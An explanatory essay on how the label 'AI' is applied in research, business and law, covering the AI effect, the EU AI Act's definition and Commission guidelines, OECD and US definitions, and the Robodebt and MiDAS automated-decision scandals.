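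The greatest advantage of learning is that it can set far more numbers than people could set by hand. Bungie avoided hand-setting about 10,350 numbers for *Halo 2*, but the small networks that imitated ELIZA had more than 50 million weights each. Typing those in nonstop at one per second would take more than a year and a half, and no designer could have worked out what most of them should be.

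## What counts as AI in research, business and law

Weizenbaum opened his 1966 paper on ELIZA by saying that once someone explains a program in plain language, "its magic crumbles away". The observer thinks "I could have written that" and moves the program from the shelf marked "intelligent" to one for curios. Weizenbaum wanted readers to reassess ELIZA in this way, and thought few programs needed it more.

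Other people later made a similar claim about the whole field, that once a computer can do something, people stop regarding it as a sign of intelligence. This is now known as the AI effect. In her 1979 history *Machines Who Think*, Pamela McCorduck described a chorus of critics who met each new success by objecting that it wasn't thinking. The computer scientist Larry Tesler said, "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet." Douglas Hofstadter made the remark famous with "AI" in place of "intelligence", which changed its subject from the abilities people admire to the programs that get called AI.

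### Did explained programs lose the name?

Chess fits the AI effect fairly well. Researchers had treated it as a central problem of AI since the 1950s, but after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, IBM said on its website that the machine did not use artificial intelligence. Chess players now usually call such programs engines. The AI label did not disappear completely, though, since Deep Blue's developers published their main account of the machine in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*.

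Expert systems also partly lost the name when suppliers began calling them "business rules" systems, but probably for a different reason. After the market collapsed, the old label reminded customers of broken promises, so suppliers had good reason to drop it even if people were still just as impressed by how the programs worked.

Game characters are the clearest exception. The people who write them know exactly how they work and still call the result AI, as Isla did in the title of his paper on *Halo 2*. Players who had memorised the ghosts' routes in *Pac-Man* found little mystery left in them, but "game AI" remained the ordinary term. In games, AI refers to a job within the program, that of controlling the characters the player doesn't control. The job is the same whether a character is simple or clever, so a character is still called AI after its workings have been explained.

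The AI effect is therefore a weak predictor of whether people will call a particular program AI. They can stop using the term because they understand how the program works or because AI has had bad publicity, and a profession can keep using it out of habit.

### How neural networks came to be called AI

Neural networks came to be called AI because they succeeded, which is almost the reverse of the AI effect. Dominique Cardon, Jean-Philippe Cointet and Antoine Mazières traced the change in a 2018 article, *Neurons Spike Back*, which combines a history of the field with an analysis of citations in scientific papers. They contrast deductive machines, which produce results from a program and data that people supply, with inductive machines, which produce the program from data and desired results that people supply.

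John McCarthy introduced the term "artificial intelligence" in a 1955 proposal for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. The proposal included networks of artificial neurons among its topics, but researchers who worked with symbols soon dominated the field. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book on the mathematical limits of simple neural networks that helped discourage other researchers from studying them. Many of those who later returned to neural networks called their work pattern recognition or machine learning rather than AI.

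That changed after 2012, when a neural network won the ImageNet contest, in which programs identify objects in photographs. Its error rate was about 15%, compared with 26% for the next best team. Technology companies hired the leading neural network researchers, and journalists and companies increasingly called their work AI. According to Cardon and colleagues, these researchers ended up with a name made prominent by the symbolic researchers who had long pushed them aside.

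Citations can show which researchers formed a community, but not why the public began to use a word differently. The contrast between the two camps also leaves out people such as Samuel, whose 1950s checkers program combined learning with hand-written features. Still, the history explains why someone today might think a hand-authored program isn't really AI, even though programs like it dominated the field for decades.

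### Companies that claimed AI they did not use

Once the label "AI" could attract money, companies had a reason to use it loosely. In 2019 the London investment firm MMC Ventures reviewed 2,830 European start-ups described as AI companies. For about 40% of them, it found no evidence that AI was important to what they sold. It also reported that start-ups labelled as AI companies raised 15% to 50% more per funding round than other software companies.

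Other firms' databases had classified many of the companies as AI companies, and a company with little incentive to correct a flattering mistake is different from one that makes a false claim. MMC also relied mainly on public information and interviews, so it may have missed some work that companies kept private. For these reasons, the 40% figure does not mean that 40% of the companies lied.

In March 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) announced settlements with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, which it found had made false claims about their use of AI. The firms paid a total of $400,000 without admitting or denying the findings. According to the SEC, Delphia had told clients that it used machine learning on their personal data to choose investments, when it had not built such a system. Delphia's case did not depend on how AI is defined, because the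 company had claimed to use a specific method.

### The definition in the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes what counts as AI a legal question. The Act bans some uses of AI and imposes duties on others, including "high-risk" uses in areas such as employment and public benefits. Most of these rules apply only to an "AI system". According to Data Protection Report, a legal blog, fines can reach 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover for a banned use and 3% for breaking the high-risk or transparency rules.

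Article 3(1) of the Act defines an AI system by seven elements, which the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) discuss in turn:

1. It is based on machines.
2. It operates with some degree of autonomy.
3. It may adapt after deployment.
4. It has objectives, whether or not anyone has stated them.
5. It "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs".
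6. Those outputs include predictions, content, recommendations and decisions.
7. They can influence a physical or virtual environment.

The word "may" in the third element makes learning after deployment optional. Most of the other elements exclude few programs. A *Pac-Man* ghost, for example, runs on a machine, moves without help, pursues a target and makes decisions that affect a virtual maze. Whether a hand-authored program counts as AI therefore depends almost entirely on what "infer" means.

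Recital 12, part of the EU AI Act's explanatory introduction, can be read as both excluding and including expert systems. It excludes systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations", and people write the rules in expert systems. But it also lists two kinds of techniques that let a system infer: machine learning and "logic- and knowledge-based approaches", which work from encoded knowledge or a symbolic representation of a task. Expert systems use the second kind.

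The Commission, the EU's executive body, tried to clarify this in guidelines that it published in February 2025 and formally adopted on 29 July. Several paragraphs cover the kinds of programs people have written since the 1960s.

| Paragraph | Type of program | Is it an AI system? |
|---|---|---|
| 39 | Early expert systems for medical diagnosis | Yes |
| 42 | Systems that speed up or approximate established optimisation methods, including some that use machine learning | No |
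| 46 | Basic data processing by fixed, human-programmed rules | No |
| 48 | A chess program that uses minimax and a heuristic evaluation function, without learning from data | No |
| 49 | Systems whose performance a basic statistical learning rule can match, even if they technically use machine learning | No |
| 55 | "Certain non-AI medical device expert systems" | No |

The Commission therefore counts some programs that learn nothing as AI and excludes some that learn. Paragraph 39 further blurs the distinction by describing expert systems as systems that "learn from knowledge" encoded by human experts, although MYCIN did not learn from its rules in the ordinary technical sense.

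### Is there a consistent principle behind the examples?

One possible principle separates rules that specify an operation from rules that supply knowledge for a program to draw conclusions from. A spreadsheet macro that adds 20% tax carries out the step its author specified. MYCIN combined hundreds of rules into a line of reasoning for each patient that nobody had written in advance. On this reading, the recital excludes the macro and includes MYCIN, even though people wrote the rules for both.

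The chess program in paragraph 48 doesn't fit. It finds its move by searching positions that its programmers never considered. If working out something new from written knowledge counts as inference, a minimax program infers at least as much as MYCIN does. Paragraph 39 also includes "search and optimisation methods" among AI techniques, and minimax is a search method.

Other parts of the text overlap in the same way. Paragraph 39 lists sorting and matching among the operations by which a knowledge-based system can "reason", but paragraph 46 excludes a database that sorts and filters records. Data Protection Report concludes that the Commission seems to include complex rules and exclude basic ones, whoever wrote them, without saying how complex rules must be to count. That is probably the best summary of the examples, but it doesn't fit the chess example, since a strong chess program is hardly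 basic.

The two invented spam filters could have different legal status even though they differ only in how their makers arrived at the points. The hand-written one falls under the recital's exclusion, but the Commission gives a spam filter trained on labelled email as an example of an AI system. A trained filter with only four words might be simple enough for the exception in paragraph 49, but that would be harder to argue for one with a few thousand.

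There is some justification for this. The Commission explains that the definition covers both the building of a system and its use, and numbers learned from data can carry over its mistakes without anyone noticing. But an inspector who had only the finished filter could not apply the definition without records of how it was made.

### ELIZA, MYCIN, a triage tree and a ghost

The definition matters most when a legal duty depends on it. If four familiar programs were on sale in the EU today, the definition would give a fairly clear answer for two of them and a doubtful one for the other two.

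| Program | Likely answer | Main consequence if it is an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| ELIZA with the DOCTOR script | Probably not an AI system | Users must know that they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious |
| MYCIN | An AI system | Probably high-risk, as medical software |
| A hand-drawn triage tree | Unclear | High-risk if hospitals use it for emergency triage |
| A *Pac-Man* ghost | Not an AI system | Almost none |

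MYCIN is the easiest to classify because it closely matches the early medical expert systems in paragraph 39. Paragraph 55 creates some doubt, since it mentions medical expert systems that are not AI, but the Commission doesn't explain which ones it means. A maker of similar software today may therefore not know what changes would move its product from one paragraph to the other.

The ghost is also fairly easy to classify, because it steers by a simple, hand-written heuristic of the kind that paragraph 48 excludes. The soldiers in *F.E.A.R.* are harder to classify, because their planner searches through a symbolic description of actions and effects. That seems to fit paragraph 39, though the classification matters little while the soldiers stay inside a game.

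The recital's exclusion fits ELIZA better than the Commission's inclusion of older language programs "based on grammatical knowledge and logical semantics". ELIZA produces content, but its rules do little more than rearrange words. Oddly, the law's requirement that chatbots identify themselves might therefore not apply to a scripted program that persuades people it is human, even though it would apply to a language model that fools nobody.

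The triage tree is the hardest to classify. Printed on paper, it isn't an AI system, because it isn't machine-based. If a hospital puts the three-question coronary care tree on a tablet, the software encodes medical knowledge and recommends a bed, like a very small expert system. But it also follows fixed instructions in a fixed order, like the basic data processing in paragraph 46 of the guidelines. Its small number of questions makes it more likely to be excluded, but the guidelines set no threshold for the number of questions, rules or steps.

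If an algorithm had built the same tree from patients' records, the hospital would have used machine learning, and the case for counting the tree as AI would be stronger. The tree might still be excluded under paragraph 49 if a basic statistical rule could perform equally well. The competing heart formula is even harder to classify because it is a logistic regression, a method central to the argument over paragraph 42.

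### What critics objected to, and what the Commission was trying to do

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a human rights organisation, criticised the first version within days. Its *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) argues that logistic regression should count as AI when it helps to make decisions about people, and that paragraph 42 properly concerns only its use in improving optimisation. Insurers and lenders commonly use regression to assess customers, as Data Protection Report points out, so many credit-scoring systems would avoid the high-risk rules if using regression were enough to take a system outside the definition.

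ICCL also objected to two of the Commission's reasons. Paragraph 42 treats many years of established use as a sign that a system does only basic data processing, and paragraph 49 excludes some systems because of their performance. Neither seems a good test of whether a system infers. Age does not change whether a method infers, and a poor prediction can do more harm than a good one. The Commission kept both passages in the version it adopted in July.

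The Commission had reasons to avoid a simple rule for what counts as AI. Recital 12 calls for enough flexibility to keep up with new technology. A definition limited to machine learning might miss new methods or hybrid systems, while one that included all automated rules would cover ordinary software. The Commission therefore warns against applying the definition mechanically and rules out any complete list of what is in or out. It also points out that most systems that meet the definition face no duties under the Act. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the definition means.

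*Analysis of EU AI Office stakeholder consultations* (2025), a report for the Commission by the Brussels research institute CEPS, covers a consultation held before the guidelines. Many respondents wanted to exclude rule-based systems, such as tax software and simple automation scripts. Others feared that developers would relabel AI as traditional software to escape scrutiny. When asked how much the phrase about inferring needed clarification, 142 respondents gave it the maximum score of 10.

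Industry groups and companies that provide or use AI made up 47.2% of respondents, and ordinary citizens 5.74%, so the responses are a poor guide to what the public would want. CEPS made two suggestions that are in tension. One was a threshold for complexity and learning, which would make the boundary clearer but leave out simple systems that do great harm. The other was to consider a system's effects on society as well as its technique.

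### What changed in 2026

In July 2026 the European Union amended the AI Act through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, often called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The changes to Article 3 revise the definition of "safety component" and add two definitions of company sizes. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, confirms that Article 3(1) did not change.

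The main change for high-risk systems was a delay. The duties for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment and public benefits, now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, start on 2 August 2028. Vera Lúcia Raposo, a legal scholar who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026). The amendment did equally little for people who wanted a clearer definition.

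Article 10 sets quality standards for the data that developers use. Under its new paragraph 6, high-risk AI systems built without training a model have to meet those standards only for the data used in testing. This provision would make little sense if every AI system had to learn from data, so it supports the view that some hand-authored systems count as AI.

In May 2026 the European Commission published draft guidance on which systems are high-risk. The general part, *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), states that not every automated decision-making system falls under the Act. It refers readers to the 2025 guidelines for the definition, so it resolves none of the contradictions.

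The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) describes a tool that checks job advertisements for discriminatory wording, using patterns and terms that human experts define and review. The Commission concludes that the tool is not high-risk because it does not recruit or select anyone, but calls it an "AI system" throughout. Searching for phrases on a list resembles ELIZA's keyword search. The tool may also use some technique that the draft doesn't mention. If it doesn't, the Commission has counted as AI a kind of program that its 2025 guidelines seem to exclude.

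### The OECD and a US statute

Much of the EU's wording comes from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, which revised its definition in November 2023. The OECD also defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to generate outputs. It adds in a separate sentence that AI systems vary in their autonomy and adaptiveness. Its 2024 explanatory memorandum covers both machine learning and symbolic systems, including symbolic systems that use representations written by people.

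Unlike the EU's recital, the OECD's definition does not exclude rules that people wrote. MYCIN easily fits the definition, and the triage tree is more likely to qualify than under the EU's text. The definition can be broad because it supports recommendations to governments and carries no fines. The OECD acknowledges in its memorandum that a law may need further criteria to narrow the definition for a particular purpose.

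The US National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which coordinates federal research, first defines AI as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. That would cover MYCIN, the tree and the ghost, and possibly not ELIZA, which mainly produces conversation. But the statute adds that AI systems perceive an environment, turn those perceptions into models "through analysis in an automated manner", and use the models to form options.

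A hand-authored system could fail at the second of these steps. MYCIN's model of infections, for example, came from doctors and programmers rather than from automated analysis. On a generous reading, though, the program built a temporary model of each patient from the answers it received. The statute mostly organises research programmes, so a court may never need to choose between these readings. The same wording would matter much more in a law that imposed penalties, and other US laws define AI differently.

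### Robodebt

Governments have seriously harmed people with automated rules that might not count as AI under the EU's definition. One well-documented example is Australia's Robodebt scheme, which demanded money from people who had received welfare payments. It began as a pilot in 2015, expanded the next year and ran until 2019.

Welfare recipients had to report their earnings every fortnight, and their payments depended on those reports. The tax office held annual figures. Robodebt compared the two. If a recipient did not supply further evidence of their earnings, it spread the annual figure evenly over the period of work shown in the tax records, often a full year of 26 fortnights.

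Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then lost her job and spent the other half on benefits, correctly reporting no income. She earned 13 × A$2,000 = A$26,000 that year. If her employer's record covered the whole year, the scheme averaged this to A$1,000 a fortnight and counted that amount as income even in the fortnights when she earned nothing. It could then demand that she repay benefits to which she had been fully entitled.

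Robodebt's calculation used simple arithmetic, with no machine learning. In 2021 Australia's Federal Court found that the government had wrongly claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it. Justice Bernard Murphy called the scheme a "massive failure of public administration". A royal commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, heard from families who had lost relatives to suicide. Its July 2023 report called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". In September 2025 the government agreed to pay victims another A$475 million in compensation.

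The formula was only part of the failure. Officials had used averaging before, but staff had done more checking. Robodebt removed much of that checking and left recipients to prove they owed nothing, sometimes by finding payslips from years earlier. The commission also found that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that the method did not fit the law.

### MiDAS

Michigan's system for unemployment benefits, MiDAS, issued fraud accusations, and from October 2013 to August 2015 it could do so without staff reviewing the case. When the system found a discrepancy between a person's claim and other records, it sent a questionnaire, often to an online account the person no longer used. Someone who did not reply within ten days could automatically receive a finding of fraud. The state then demanded the benefits back with penalties of up to four times the amount, and could take the money from wages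 and tax refunds.

The state's Unemployment Insurance Agency later reviewed 22,427 of these automated findings and reversed about 93%. Findings in which staff had played some part were also often wrong. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that people could seek damages from the state for violations of their constitutional rights, and the state agreed to a $20 million settlement that year.

Newspapers have often called MiDAS an algorithm and sometimes AI. Published accounts of its fraud findings describe comparisons of records, fixed deadlines and preset consequences, not a model trained on earlier cases. It is probably closer to the basic data processing that the Commission excludes than to MYCIN.

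### Should harmful rules escape because nothing was learned?

The uses that went wrong in Australia and Michigan resemble ones that the EU considers high-risk. McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* explains that Annex III of the AI Act includes AI systems that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential benefits. The Act also mentions systems for reducing or reclaiming such benefits. But the list applies only to AI systems. A European agency that trained a model to estimate who had been overpaid would probably have to manage risks, keep records and arrange human oversight, while one that just divided annual income by 26 could probably avoid those duties under the Act, even if it wrongly accused many people.

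The strongest argument for including hand-authored systems is that a false demand for money harms a family just as much when a person chose the formula. Excluding written rules could also reward an agency for replacing a carefully tested model with a crude calculation. At least some of the duties would be practical, since Article 10 of the EU AI Act already adapts its data standards to systems built without training.

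People who favour a narrow definition can reply that a broad one would cover much of the software governments use. The heating allowance program, with its two questions about age and income, faithfully translates a law into code. Its makers would gain little from a risk assessment designed for systems whose behaviour is hard to predict, and applicants might wait longer for their money. Written rules can also be easier to challenge. A lawyer could use a page of arithmetic to show that averaging was wrong, while challenging a learned model might require an expert and access to its training data.

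Robodebt was unlawful under existing rules that weren't specific to AI. Its critics needed someone to enforce those rules, and officials who ignored legal advice might have resisted new rules too. In the EU, data protection law already restricts some decisions made entirely by automated means, whether or not the system uses machine learning, so it can apply to programs that the AI Act doesn't cover.

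These are good reasons not to call every program AI, but weaker reasons to leave harmful automation unsupervised. Easily readable rules protect people only when people can see them. Many Robodebt recipients received a demand without a usable explanation of the averaging behind it, and the government kept using the method for years until a court case forced it to stop. Existing protections also depended on how much human involvement an agency could claim. Michigan's poor results even with staff involved suggest that protections shouldn't depend on this.

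The better solution is to base the basic duties on the decision being made, and add duties only for the risks of machine learning. An agency that automatically cuts benefits or accuses people of fraud should have to test its system, explain each decision and offer a quick appeal to a person with the power to change it. If it uses a trained model, it should also have to examine the training data. A simple eligibility calculator could meet the basic duties with little work, because its rules are short and its makers can check them against the law.

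Australia's royal commission similarly recommended a consistent legal framework for automation in government services, with a clear way to seek a review, plain-language explanations, and publication of the business rules and algorithms so that independent experts could examine them. It also recommended a body to monitor and audit automated decisions. These proposals would apply whether or not the program counts as AI.
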